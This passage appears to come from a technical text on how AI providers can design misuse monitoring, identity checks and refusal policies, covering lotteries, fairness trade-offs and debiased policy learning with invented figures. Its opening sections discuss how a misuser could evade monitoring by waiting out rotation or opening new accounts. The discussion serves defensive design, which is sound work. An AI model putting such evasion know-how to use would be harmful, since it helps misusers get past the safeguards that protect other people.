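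The Belgian police rotated their speed checks between roads, and Eeckhout and colleagues suggest that they did so to share the burden fairly. Rotation works on roads because few drivers will postpone a trip by hours to save a few minutes, but a misuser of an AI model could often wait a week until monitoring moved to other users. A provider could instead draw lots and tell users which group they are in. Everyone would then have the same chance of being monitored, but only if people could not try again with a new account.

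*Predictive Policing* presents a model in which predicting crime better can lead to more of it. It proposes structuring the information police receive so that they direct their efforts toward people they can deter. A risk score might likewise direct monitoring toward users who would misuse the AI model anyway, leaving too little monitoring to deter the others.

### Repeated attempts

A lottery may only delay a determined user who can retry. In the previous section, a provider with α = 2 checked 69% of accounts in the profile. If a misuser abandons each checked account and opens another, they will need 3.2 accounts on average to get one that isn't checked, and ten accounts will be enough 98% of the time. If every risky user did this, the provider would still burden 55 of the 80 legitimate users in every 100 but prevent almost no harm.

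Opening accounts costs something, so the lottery still deters some people. At a 69% check rate, another attempt is worthwhile only if it costs less than 31% of what the misuser would gain from an unchecked account. If attempts cost less than that, the provider has to choose between checking everybody and checking nobody. The provider could also attach the result of the draw to the person instead of the account, so that a new account gets the same result.

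Repetition can also help the provider if one detection ends a user's access permanently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and detects 80% of the faults in them. The chance of finding a given fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three. If a provider monitors 20% of sessions, a misuser who needs a single session has an 80% chance of finishing without being monitored, while one who needs ten sessions has an 11% chance.

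A ban that users can easily get around is also a weak penalty. If the only loss is the price of a new account, say f = 0.1 with g = 1, the monitoring rate needed for deterrence rises from 20% to 91%. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that identity verification hinders repeated misuse, because a banned user must pass verification again to regain access.

### Models of access to AI systems

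Recent work on AI access uses some of these ideas. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends vetting users of models with dangerous capabilities and penalising attempts to evade monitoring, which would raise f. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes treating AI oversight as a security game, in which a defender commits to a plan for using limited auditing capacity and an attacker responds. It calls for richer models of attackers and for tests that resemble real AI systems. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) models people who adjust their use of AI to a known detector.

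*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes anonymous use of deliberately limited models, registration and identification for stronger ones, and access to the most capable only for vetted organisations. The proposal is conceptual, but Braverman and Garg's result suggests a way to check it. Users have no reason to lie about who they are if the extra access in a higher tier is worth no more to them than the effort and money needed to lie successfully. The most capable models are worth the most to a misuser, so their tier needs the vetting that is hardest to cheat.

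## What fairness requirements cost in theory

A rule that singles out a protected group is hardest to judge when the groups really do differ in risk. Suppose that the accounts in the identity-check example come from two countries and form two groups of equal size, A and B. In group A 30% of accounts are risky, and in group B 10%. A check still has an effect of +3 on a risky account and −1 on a legitimate one. (All the AI figures in this section are invented.)

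The average effect of a check is then 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 = +0.2 in group A and 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 = −0.6 in group B. A provider that is allowed to use group membership and wants the lowest mean regret checks everyone in A and nobody in B, which gains 0.1 per user over checking nobody. A provider that is not allowed to use group membership checks nobody and forgoes this gain. But checking only group A burdens all its legitimate members because of what other members do, while sparing those in group B.

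People who object to that rule may want different things. They may want the provider to ignore the group, so that two accounts that differ only in nationality get the same decision. They may want *equal error rates*, meaning the provider checks the same share of legitimate accounts and misses the same share of risky ones in both groups. They may care about inequality of welfare among all users, whichever group the worst-off belong to. Or they may want the provider to treat similar users alike, which allows a lottery only if "alike" means the same chance rather than the same decision.

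When the provider knows only an account's group, equal error rates require it to check the same share of A and B, which reduces the gain by 0.1 per user, as a ban does. A looser standard reduces it less. If the shares of legitimate accounts checked in the two groups may differ by up to 20 percentage points, the best rule checks 20% of group A by lottery and nobody in group B, for a gain of 0.02 per user. A fairness limit can therefore make a fractional rule best even under mean regret. A provider that also rules out lotteries loses the 0.02 gain.

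### Proxies and better features

A ban limits the inputs a rule can use, but someone still has to choose the rule. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a designer who cares about fairness and controls the inputs, while another person chooses the rule. In the main model, that person cares only about accuracy and will use any remaining proxies for the group. The paper cites research that identified gender almost perfectly from purchase data, and other work in which bans on using group identity in admissions led organisations to rely on proxies in ways that reduced both efficiency and equity.

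Suppose that 80% of accounts in group A and 20% in group B use a certain interface language, but language is otherwise unrelated to risk. Among accounts that use it, the average effect of a check is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.6 = +0.04, so a provider that is not allowed to use nationality checks every account that uses the language. This gains 0.02 per user and burdens 80% of the legitimate accounts in A and 20% of those in B, a gap of 60 percentage points. The lottery described above had the same gain with a gap of only 20 points, but the provider had to use nationality to run it.

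A feature that is closely related to risk has the opposite effect. Suppose the sign from the earlier example flags half of the risky accounts and 5% of the legitimate ones in both groups. A check is worthwhile when an account has more than a 25% chance of being risky. That chance is 81% in group A and 53% in group B among flagged accounts, and 18% and 6% among unflagged ones. The provider therefore checks flagged accounts in both groups and gains 0.26 per user. Knowing the group would not change any of its decisions, so a ban on using group membership would not reduce this gain. Error rates are also equal across the groups. A provider should find out how much a protected feature adds to the others before arguing over whether to use it.

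### Why a score cannot be fair in every way

Even the flag in that example fails one common fairness test, because a flagged account in group A is much more likely to be risky than a flagged account in group B. A score is *calibrated* if, in each group, 40% of the accounts with a score of 0.4 are risky, and so on for every other score. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that when groups differ in their share of risky members, a calibrated score cannot meet both of two other conditions unless it predicts perfectly. The conditions are that legitimate members have the same average score in each group, and that risky members do too.

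The proof is short. Let x be the average score of legitimate accounts and y the average score of risky ones, and assume that both are the same in A and B. Calibration makes the total score in each group equal to its number of risky accounts, so

0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3 and 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.1.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every legitimate account scores 0 and every risky one scores 1.

With an imperfect score, the conflict can be large. If a calibrated score averages 0.5 for risky accounts in both groups, it must average 0.21 for legitimate accounts in A and 0.06 in B. Alexandra Chouldechova published a related result for yes-or-no predictions in 2017. If a flag catches half of the risky accounts in each group, and 60% of the accounts it flags in each group are risky, it also flags 14% of the legitimate accounts in A and 4% in B.

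With a calibrated score, a provider can minimise mean regret by using a single cutoff of 25% for everybody. To equalise the burden on legitimate accounts, it would usually have to set a higher cutoff for group A than for group B, which requires using group membership. Ignoring group membership therefore generally conflicts with equalising error rates. Better engineering reduces this conflict only to the extent that it brings the score closer to perfect prediction.

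### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Liang and colleagues ask which rules remain defensible across a wide range of views about fairness. One rule dominates another if neither group's average loss is higher, the gap between the groups is no wider, and at least one of these three measures is strictly better. The *fairness-accuracy frontier* consists of the outcomes of rules that no other available rule dominates. A planner will choose a point on it whether they minimise total loss or care most about the worse-off group or the gap.

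Using regret as the loss, the example gives the following outcomes.

| Rule | Uses the group? | Regret, A | Regret, B | Gap | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nobody | No | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Check 75% of everybody | No | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Check all of A, none of B | Yes | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Check all of A, two-thirds of B | Yes | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

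Some rule that uses a user's group dominates every rule that ignores it. Banning the use of group is, in a sense, worst for a planner who insists on equal regret, because the ban raises both groups' regret from 0.70 to 0.75.

This follows from a general theorem. Liang and colleagues call a set of inputs *group-balanced* if each group's best rule gives that group a lower loss than the other group, and *group-skewed* otherwise. The inputs in the example are group-balanced because the best group-blind rule for A, checking everybody, leaves A with less regret than B, and the best one for B, checking nobody, leaves B with less regret than A. The theorem shows that under a slightly stricter version of balance, excluding group identity is worse for every planner with preferences of this kind. A companion result shows that if the designer can use group identity, excluding any other input that would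 change some decisions in both groups is also worse for every such planner.

According to the theory, some planner in the class would choose a policy that harms both groups in order to narrow a gap if and only if inputs are skewed. The sign that flags half of the risky accounts is a skewed input. With it, the same rule is best for both groups, and regret is 0.49 in group A and 0.20 in group B. A provider that cannot use group membership can close this gap only by also checking 59% of unflagged accounts, which raises regret to 0.61 in both groups. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31% of subjects preferred a more equal division that left everybody with less, so planners who would accept this trade do exist, although other experiments found fewer of them.

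The theorem on bans compares excluding group identity with supplying it in any form the designer chooses, including a deliberately noisy one. Giving the raw data to a team that cares only about accuracy may be worse than a ban. In one of the paper's examples, a test predicts perfectly for one group and is right 60% of the time for the other. Without the test, both groups have an error rate of 50%. With it, the rates are 0% and 40%, so a designer who cares only about the gap between the groups' error rates bans it. If the designer can also use group identity, it can add noise to the better-predicted group's results and bring both error rates to 40%.

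An analyst can test whether inputs are skewed. In hospital data on 48,784 patients, Liang and colleagues found that even the rule that best predicted serious illness for Black patients had a higher error rate for them (4.2%) than for white patients (1.9%), which means those inputs are skewed. In a second dataset, on whether diabetes patients would return to hospital, error rates were about 39% for both women and men under either group's best rule, and fairness and accuracy hardly conflicted.

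All of these results depend on what the planner counts as a gap. If the gap is the difference between groups in the share of legitimate accounts checked, then a rule that checks nobody has no gap, and no other rule dominates it. A planner who insists on checking the same share of legitimate accounts in each group therefore loses nothing from a ban. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) extends the frontier to cases like this, where accuracy and fairness have different measures.

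### Choosing the fairest efficient rule

In *Fair Policy Targeting*, Viviano and Bradic (2020) reject policies that narrow the gap between groups by harming everybody. Their planner first discards every rule for which some other rule would make one group better off without making the other worse off. From the remaining rules, called *Pareto optimal*, the planner picks the least unfair by whatever measure it prefers. In their illustration, a programme has a limited number of places, and unfairness is the gap between two groups' benefits. Treating nobody would eliminate the gap but waste every place, so the planner instead fills all the places and chooses who gets them so as to make the gap small.

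The more common method of maximising total welfare subject to a cap on unfairness can leave both groups worse off than necessary. Viviano and Bradic avoid this by considering only Pareto-optimal rules, each of which maximises some weighted average of the two groups' welfare. They estimate the best achievable value for a grid of weights, then search for the least unfair rule that reaches one of those values, so the planner does not have to choose the weights in advance. The estimated rule's excess unfairness shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data.

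In the identity-check example, the method's answer depends on whose welfare counts toward each group's total. In the table above, group A's regret includes attacks by its risky members on strangers. Checking all of A and none of B is then the only Pareto-optimal rule, so the planner must choose it however unfair it seems.

A second accounting assigns welfare to whoever experiences it. Each check lowers the account holder's welfare by 1 unit, and a check on a risky account prevents 4 units of harm on average. Checking all of group A therefore prevents 1.2 units of harm per member of A, or 0.6 per user if the harm would have fallen evenly on everybody. Members of A lose 0.4 units each on average, and members of B gain 0.6. Checking nobody is now Pareto optimal too, and it creates no gap between the two groups' changes in welfare, so a planner who measures unfairness by that gap would choose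 it. This accounting seems better for misuse, since the legitimate members of group A get no special benefit when the provider stops the risky ones.

### Inequality of welfare among all users

A provider might care about the worst-off users, whatever their group. *Equality-Minded Treatment Choice* (Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2021) studies planners who give more weight to people with worse outcomes. One criterion that does this is average welfare multiplied by one minus the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. This equals average welfare minus half the average difference in welfare between two people picked at random.

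Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that such a planner never needs a lottery. Any fractional rule is a mixture of all-or-nothing rules, and under these criteria a mixture never scores higher than the best rule in it. A lottery gives people who were alike different outcomes, and these criteria penalise that difference. Regret aversion favours lotteries because it averages over the accounts of each kind before penalising inequality.

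The table below applies the Gini criterion to identity checks. The theorem assumes that treating one person does not affect others. That is false when checks protect strangers, but the pattern is the same here. Welfare is measured relative to a world with no attacks and no checks, in which everybody is equally well off.

| Rule | Average welfare | Gini criterion, harm spread evenly | Gini criterion, each attack hits one user |
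|---|---|---|---|
| Check nobody | −0.80 | −0.80 | −1.59 |
| Check group A only | −0.70 | −0.95 | −1.15 |
| Check half of all users by lottery | −0.90 | −1.15 | −1.55 |
| Check everybody | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

If harm is spread evenly, the planner checks nobody, because checking group A would burden only half the users. If each attack harms a single user by 100 units, the victims are by far the worst off, and the planner checks everybody. Concern for the worst-off can therefore make a provider either stricter or more lenient, depending on how concentrated the harm is.

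The criterion is *anonymous*, meaning it depends only on how many people have each outcome, not on who they are. It gives the same score whether the burdened half all share a nationality or come equally from both countries. It therefore does not measure whether a rule discriminates, so a provider that cares about discrimination needs a separate requirement.

To estimate the best rule, Kitagawa and Tetenov predict the whole distribution of outcomes under each candidate rule and pick the rule whose distribution scores highest. They have to limit the candidates to a class that is not too complex, or the estimate would fit random noise in the sample. The expected loss compared with the best rule in the class again shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, and no method can guarantee a faster rate.

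Burgh and Melo (2026), in *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects*, extend this kind of analysis to data in which people chose whether to take part. Their planner might maximise average welfare among the worst-off tenth of the population. They consider only rules that do not use lotteries. In college attendance data, such a planner moved places towards people with lower welfare without giving extra weight to any named group, but in job-training data risk aversion did not change the allocation. Because the method uses average welfare among people with the same recorded characteristics, it can miss inequality among them. This matters for AI misuse, where one user in such a group may suffer nearly all of the harm.

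### Testing whether a rule could be fairer

In US discrimination law, an organisation can defend a policy that falls more heavily on a protected class by showing that it serves a legitimate need. The defence fails if a less discriminatory policy would serve the same need. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, offer a statistical test for whether such an alternative exists. These laws apply to particular settings such as employment and lending, but a provider could use the test on its own rules in any setting.

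The analyst splits the data in two, searches for a better rule in one part, and uses the other to test whether that rule is more accurate for both groups and fairer. An analyst could try many splits and report only the most favourable. Auerbach and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure over several splits and conclude that an improvement exists only if the median p-value is below half the usual threshold.

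They applied the test to a hospital algorithm that enrolled the 3% of patients with the highest risk scores in a special care programme. Enrolled Black patients had on average between 1.2 and 1.6 more chronic illnesses than enrolled white patients, depending on how the data were split, so Black patients had to be sicker to get in. An alternative algorithm that predicted illness cut the gap to between 0.1 and 0.4 and selected sicker patients in both groups. By the formal test, the hospital could have reduced the disparity by 64% without losing accuracy for either group. This was possible because the original algorithm predicted the cost of care instead of the need for it. A provider might find similar room for improvement in a classifier that it trained to imitate past refusals instead of to predict harm.

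Failing to find an improvement is weaker evidence than finding one, because the data may be too few or the analyst may have searched badly. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, rely less on such a search by estimating the frontier itself. For each pair of weights on the two groups' losses, they estimate the lowest weighted total loss that any rule can reach. Together, these totals determine the frontier. An analyst can then test whether excluding a feature is optimal, or measure how far the current rule is from the fairest point.

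Both methods require the outcome for every user in the data, which providers rarely know. Suppose that reviewers examined every account in group A but only a third of those in group B, and that the provider recorded unexamined accounts as legitimate. Even if 30% of accounts in each group were risky, the records would show 30% in group A and 10% in group B. A provider that relied on these records would check only group A, even though the two groups are equally risky.

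Liu and colleagues address the case in which outcomes are missing for some people, as when a court never learns whether a person it jailed would have reoffended. When accuracy is the share of correct decisions and fairness is measured by the difference between the groups' selection rates, their method can sometimes show that a rule is off the frontier whatever the missing outcomes were. It then constructs a single replacement that, for any possible values of those outcomes, is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. If recorded features fully explain whose outcomes are missing, and everyone had some chance of having their outcome observed, the analyst can estimate the frontier itself. They have not yet published an application to real data.

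### Equal chances or equal treatment

Manski's distinction between equal treatment before and after the draw describes the dispute over lotteries but doesn't settle it. Defenders of lotteries usually have scarce benefits in mind. Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argued in 2024 that when machine learning allocates scarce resources, fairness often requires randomness, because every person's claim to the resource should be taken into account. A strict ranking gives nothing to someone just below the cutoff, even though an error in the score may have put them there.

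This argument applies well to some of a provider's decisions. If 300 equally qualified researchers apply for 100 places in a programme that gives access to a less restricted model, the provider must treat similar applicants differently, and a lottery at least gives them equal chances. The same is true when staff can review only 100 of 1,000 similar accounts. Identity checks are different because the provider could usually check everybody or nobody, so scarcity does not force it to hold a lottery.

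Lotteries that narrow a gap between groups are even harder to defend. In the frontier example, the provider equalises regret by checking two-thirds of group B, where checks do more harm than good on average. This makes nobody in group A better off. Liang and colleagues leave open what a designer could achieve if procedural fairness ruled out adding random noise to a rule's inputs.

A lottery also changes what a provider can tell the people it restricts. A user who loses the draw can dispute only the odds, whereas under a cutoff they could dispute the evidence behind their score. But losing the draw doesn't indicate that the provider suspects them.

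Lotteries have another advantage when several providers rely on the same classifier. Under a strict cutoff, every provider refuses a legitimate researcher whom the classifier wrongly flags. If three providers each independently refused flagged users with 50% probability, the researcher would have an 87.5% chance of getting access from at least one of them, and so would a misuser with the same flag.

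## Learning a rule from data with debiased estimates

The rules described so far depend on treatment effects that a provider has to estimate from its own records. In those records, staff usually had reasons for checking some accounts and not others, and the estimates usually come from machine learning. Either can lead to the wrong rule. (All the AI figures below are invented.)

### Scoring a rule on past decisions

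Suppose a provider has logs on 1,000 accounts with the identity-check profile. Staff read the account histories and checked 80% of the 200 risky accounts and 10% of the 800 legitimate ones. Average welfare was −1 for checked accounts, −4 for unchecked risky accounts and 0 for unchecked legitimate ones. If an analyst compares the average for checked accounts (−1) with the average for unchecked accounts (−0.21), a check seems to lower welfare by 0.79, but its true average effect is −0.2. If the provider valued each harm at 150 units instead of 100, the true average effect would be +0.2, but the comparison would still give −0.68.

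Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, study a method called *empirical welfare maximisation*. The analyst lists the rules that the provider would be willing to use, estimates the average welfare under each, and picks the highest. To estimate welfare under a rule, the analyst keeps only the accounts that staff happened to treat as the rule would have, and weights each one by the inverse of the chance of that treatment:

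score(δ) = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ · 1{Dᵢ = δ(Wᵢ)} / P(Dᵢ = δ(Wᵢ) | Xᵢ).

Here Yᵢ is the account's welfare outcome, and Dᵢ is 1 if staff checked it and 0 otherwise. Staff left only one in five risky accounts unchecked, so each of those 40 accounts counts five times, once for itself and four times for accounts that staff checked. The score is −0.8 for checking nobody and −1 for checking everybody, which gives the correct difference of −0.2.

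With a long enough list of rules, some rule will score well by luck. The usual measure of a list's complexity is its *VC dimension*, v, the largest number of accounts that the rules on it can split into checked and unchecked in every possible way. For cutoffs on a weighted sum of d features, v is d + 1. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in the working-paper version of *Who should be treated?*, prove that mean regret, averaged over possible samples, is at most a constant times

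(M/κ) · √(v/n),

where M is the range of possible outcomes and κ is the smallest chance that any kind of account had of either treatment. Regret here is the loss compared with the best rule on the list, not with the oracle.

The core of the proof is that if no rule's score is wrong by more than some amount, the chosen rule can be worse than the best one by at most twice that amount, because the chosen rule's score may be too high and the best rule's too low. The rest of the proof puts an upper bound on the largest error across the list. Kitagawa and Tetenov also show that no method can guarantee a rate faster than 1/√n without further assumptions.

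Limiting the list of rules also avoids Stoye's conclusion that, with enough distinct profiles, minimax regret leads to a rule that does not use the data. But a better rule may exist off the list, and the regret in this theorem does not include the loss from missing it.

An analyst might instead fit a regression to the effects and intervene wherever the predicted effect is positive. This can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose risk scores of 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, and checking accounts with those scores has effects of −0.5, −0.5 and +2.5. The best straight line through these effects predicts −1, +0.5 and +2, so the provider would wrongly check accounts with a score of 2. Empirical welfare maximisation over cutoffs would check only accounts with a score of 3, because that cutoff gives the largest total benefit.

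Adding a constant to every outcome should not change which rule scores highest, but in a finite sample it can, because the weights do not sum to exactly the same total under every rule. Kitagawa and Tetenov recommend subtracting the sample average from all outcomes before scoring the rules. Otherwise, a provider could change who gets checked by choosing a different zero point for welfare.

### Correcting machine-learned effects

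An analyst knows each account's chance of a check in a randomised trial, but has to estimate it from ordinary logs. With estimated chances, empirical welfare maximisation generally converges more slowly than 1/√n, because errors in the estimates directly affect the scores.

Using machine learning to predict outcomes and then acting on the predicted effects has a similar problem. Many machine-learning methods pull their predictions towards each other to avoid fitting noise, so they understate the differences between accounts. A naive rule uses these predictions as if they were exact, so nothing corrects their errors.

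Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, combine the two kinds of estimate so that each corrects the other. Their score for an account is

Γ = γ̂₁ − γ̂₀ + (Y − γ̂₁)/π̂ if staff checked it, and

Γ = γ̂₁ − γ̂₀ − (Y − γ̂₀)/(1 − π̂) if they did not.

The hats mark estimates, and π is the chance that an account is checked given its full features. The first part of each formula is the predicted effect. The second part corrects it using the difference between the account's actual and predicted outcomes. For each rule, the provider then adds up Γ over the accounts the rule checks, subtracts the total over the accounts it leaves alone, and picks the rule with the largest result. The scores can use all of X even if the rules on the list use only W.

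Adding a correction like this is called *debiasing*. The score is *doubly robust*, meaning its average is right if either the predicted outcomes or the estimated chances are right. If both are slightly wrong, the error in the average is roughly the product of the two errors. For example, if the predicted outcome with a check is off by 0.5 and the estimated chance of a check is off by 10%, the estimated effect is off by about 0.05.

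A single account's score can be far from the true effect. Take the unchecked risky accounts in the logs above, and assume the predictions are exactly right. Γ is 3 − 4/0.2 = −17 for an account that does no harm, and 3 + 96/0.2 = 483 for one that causes a harm worth 100 units. Since 4% of these accounts cause harm, the average is 3, which is the correct effect. But when harms are rare, this average is very noisy because a handful of accounts largely determine it.

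The correction also fails if the analyst uses the same accounts to train the models and to correct their predictions. A flexible model partly memorises the outcomes it was trained on, so its errors on those accounts are too small, and so is the correction. Athey and Wager therefore use *cross-fitting*. They divide the data into several parts, or folds, and compute the scores in each fold with models trained on the others.

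With these scores, mean regret again falls in proportion to √(v/n), even though staff's decision probabilities are unknown. This holds if the typical errors of both sets of predictions shrink faster than n^(−1/4), a much slower rate than 1/√n. A smaller error in one set can also make up for a larger error in the other. Opocher regards this extension to observational data as the paper's main contribution. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this guarantee holds only for large samples. It also requires the analyst to find the exact best rule on the list, which can be hard to compute.

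None of this helps if staff acted on something the logs do not contain, such as the tone of a phone call. In that case, Athey and Wager's method can use an *instrument*, which is something that affects the outcome only by influencing the decision. If accounts were randomly assigned to stricter or more lenient reviewers, the reviewer could serve as the instrument. The analyst would also have to assume that, among similar accounts, checks have the same average effect on those that only some reviewers would check as on those that all reviewers would treat the same way.

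### The procedure for squared regret

In *Leave No One Undermined*, Kitagawa and colleagues adapt these tools to a provider with regret aversion α = 2. The share to check in each profile is then the part of the profile's total τ² that comes from accounts the check helps. Squaring makes errors in the predicted effects more troublesome. If the estimate is τ̂ = τ + ε, then

τ̂² = τ² + 2τε + ε².

When ε is small, the middle term is the main problem, because it shrinks only as fast as ε does. The debiased procedure adds a correction that averages 2τ̂(τ − τ̂) when the probabilities of a check are correct. The corrected weight then averages τ² − ε², with no middle term.

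In the identity-check example, suppose a machine-learning method moves both estimated effects halfway to their average of −0.2. The estimate becomes +1.4 instead of +3 for risky accounts, and −0.6 instead of −1 for legitimate accounts. A very large sample would give the following results.

| Weights | Risky accounts | Legitimate accounts | Share to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects, squared | 9 | 1 | 69% |
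| Estimated effects, squared | 1.96 | 0.36 | 58% |
| Estimated effects, squared and corrected | 6.44 | 0.84 | 66% |

The full procedure has five steps.

1. Split the accounts at random into at least two folds of about the same size.
2. For each fold, use the other folds to estimate welfare with the check, γ₁(x), and without it, γ₀(x). Use them also to estimate two *balancing weights*, ω₁ = 2τ/π and ω₀ = 2τ/(1 − π).
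3. Give each account a corrected weight ξ. This is (γ̂₁ − γ̂₀)² + ω̂₁(Y − γ̂₁) if staff checked the account, and (γ̂₁ − γ̂₀)² − ω̂₀(Y − γ̂₀) if they did not.
4. Label each account 1 if its estimated effect is zero or positive and 0 otherwise. Predict this label from the usable features W by least squares, with the weights ξ.
5. Replace any predicted share below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1.

In step 2, the analyst can find the balancing weights without estimating the chance of a check, which avoids dividing by an estimate that may be close to zero. For any function g of the features, the average of D·ω₁·g must equal the average of 2τ·g, and ω₀ must satisfy a corresponding condition. The analyst looks for weights that nearly satisfy these conditions for many choices of g, with a penalty on large weights.

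With only a few profiles, step 4 means dividing the total weight of the accounts labelled 1 in each profile by the total weight of all accounts in that profile. With continuous features, such as account age, Kitagawa and colleagues fit a smooth curve made from a fixed set of simple functions. Least squares is easy to compute and remains manageable when the provider limits the number of checks. Mean regret is harder to work with because the best all-or-nothing rule can change abruptly when the estimates change slightly.

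The procedure corrects the weights but not the labels, even though a small error in an estimated effect can change a label from 0 to 1. This does little damage because small errors change labels only for accounts whose effect is close to zero. Those accounts have a weight close to zero on average, and how the provider treats them hardly affects squared regret.

### How fast the procedure learns

Kitagawa and colleagues prove that the average excess squared regret, the amount by which the learned rule's loss exceeds the best possible loss, can fall in proportion to 1/n. This result requires the best rule to have a fixed, finite-dimensional form, such as a curve with five coefficients. A provider with a fixed number of profiles meets this condition if it fits a separate share to each profile.

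The other assumptions are more demanding. The logs must meet the two conditions for recovering τ(x) from records, one of which is overlap, and outcomes must be bounded. The functions of W in the rule must be distinct enough, and the effects large enough, for the least-squares problem to have a stable solution. The typical error in predicted outcomes must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), and the product of that error and the typical error in the balancing weights must shrink faster than 1/√n.

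The 1/n rate applies to squared regret and the 1/√n rate to mean regret, so the two are not directly comparable. In the identity-check example, a provider that checks a share δ of accounts instead of the best share, δ*, has an excess squared regret of 2.6(δ − δ*)². Sampling error in the share typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so its square shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Checking 59% of accounts instead of 69% adds only 0.026 to the unavoidable loss of 0.55. Mean regret is not this flat near its minimum, because an all-or-nothing rule based on an estimate with the wrong sign loses the full size of the effect.

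To get a stronger result, Kitagawa and colleagues add a *margin condition*, which limits how many accounts have effects close to zero. For some positive power m and small values of t, the share of accounts with |τ| ≤ t must be at most a constant times tᵐ. (The paper's symbol for m is α, which is unrelated to regret aversion.) Under this condition, the procedure is *asymptotically efficient*, meaning that in large samples it does as well as an analyst who already knew the outcome functions and balancing weights.

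The margin condition fails if some accounts have an effect of exactly zero. Identity checks burden everybody, so they probably meet the condition, but monitoring that harmless users never notice might not. The 1/n rate does not depend on the margin condition. A margin condition also speeds up learning under mean regret if the oracle's rule is on the provider's list. Kitagawa and Tetenov show that the rate is then n^(−(1+m)/(2+m)), which is n^(−2/3) for m = 1 and approaches 1/n as m grows.

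### When the correction makes things worse

Kitagawa and colleagues say it is not entirely clear how far their results need debiasing. The correction reduces bias but adds noise, and it can make some weights negative. In the logs above, an unchecked risky account that does no harm has a weight of 9 − 30 × 4 = −111, and one that causes harm has a weight of 2,889. These weights average 9, as they should, but in a sample with few harms their average can be far from 9.

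They also describe a simpler *plug-in* rule, which squares the estimated effects without correction. The table below shows both methods applied to the logs of 1,000 accounts, including 40 unchecked risky ones. For the corrected method, I assume that the predictions and balancing weights are exactly right, which favours it. The plug-in rule uses simple averages from the same logs.

| Harms among the 40 accounts | Probability | Share to check, corrected | Share to check, plug-in |
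|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 0% | 36% |
| 2 | 26% | 79% | 80% |
| 3 | 14% | 88% | 91% |

The best share is 69%. Both methods are unreliable with so few harms, but only the corrected one would have everybody checked when the sample contains no harms. The total weight in such a sample is negative, so the least-squares formula gives the worst share instead of the best. An analyst should therefore confirm that the total weight is positive in every profile before using the result. With 100,000 accounts, the corrected share would usually be between about 64% and 73%.

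Kitagawa and colleagues prove that the chance of this kind of failure shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. They suspect that a plug-in rule without cross-fitting might improve as fast with more data as their own rule does, but leave the question open. They report results for both rules when they apply them to real data. A provider should do the same, and treat a large difference between the two as a sign that it has too little data.

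When the best rule does not fit any fixed form, Kitagawa and colleagues derive a limit on how fast any method can learn, but they do not prove that their own method reaches that limit. They also have no performance guarantee for rules learned when the number of checks is capped.

### Why AI logs are hard to learn from

All of these methods need overlap, which a provider loses wherever its classifier refuses every request, for example at scores of 0.5 or more. In that case κ in the earlier bound is zero, so the bound is infinite and more logs of the same kind do not help.

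The failure is easy to miss because a machine-learning model still predicts outcomes for the refused requests. Many models fit the answered requests equally well but disagree about the refused ones. Debiasing cannot show which model is right, because it needs actual outcomes to compare with the predictions.

A provider may have some overlap by accident. If it moved its cutoff last year, its logs contain both answers and refusals for requests that fall between the two cutoffs. Comparing their outcomes is fair only if the people sending those requests did not change at the same time, which is doubtful when users respond to the rule.

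A fractional rule preserves overlap, as long as the provider records the lottery's probabilities. But when step 5 sets a profile's share to exactly 0 or 1, the provider stops learning about one of the two options for that profile.

### Answering a few refused requests at random

The most direct remedy is to randomise a small share of decisions. Mistakes do the least harm in borderline cases, where the two options have similar value, and those cases are also the most useful for setting the cutoff.

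Suppose that answering a request is worth 1 unit, that a resulting harm counts as a loss of 50 units, and that the provider is unsure about requests scoring between 0.5 and 0.6. It should answer them if fewer than 2% lead to harm. If the true rate is 1%, a random sample of 1,600 answers will lead to about 16 harms and a net gain of 800 units. It will also estimate the rate with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, which is precise enough to justify moving the cutoff. If the true rate is 3%, the same experiment will lead to about 48 harms and a net loss of 800 units.

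Estimating the rate of a rare harm with a standard error of a quarter of that rate takes about 16 observed harms, whether the rate is one in a hundred or one in a million. For a harm such as help with a biological weapon, the experiment would become indefensible long before it produced a useful estimate. The provider could instead have experts review answers without sending them to users. This would show whether the answers were dangerous, but not how many users would have misused them.

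Testing stricter rules is easier to defend. If the provider randomly checks some accounts that it would normally leave alone, the worst result is usually a needless burden on those users. But a provider that runs only these experiments will learn where it has been too lenient, not where it has been too strict.

A provider can also adjust its decisions as results arrive. In *Functional Sequential Treatment Allocation*, Kock, Preinerstorfer and Veliyev (2018) study how to assign treatments to people who arrive one at a time. Their policy chooses the option with the highest estimated value plus a bonus that is larger for options tried less often. For n people, expected total regret grows no faster than roughly √(n log n), so expected regret per person approaches zero. The number of people who get the worse option also grows more slowly than n, which they interpret as an ethical guarantee.

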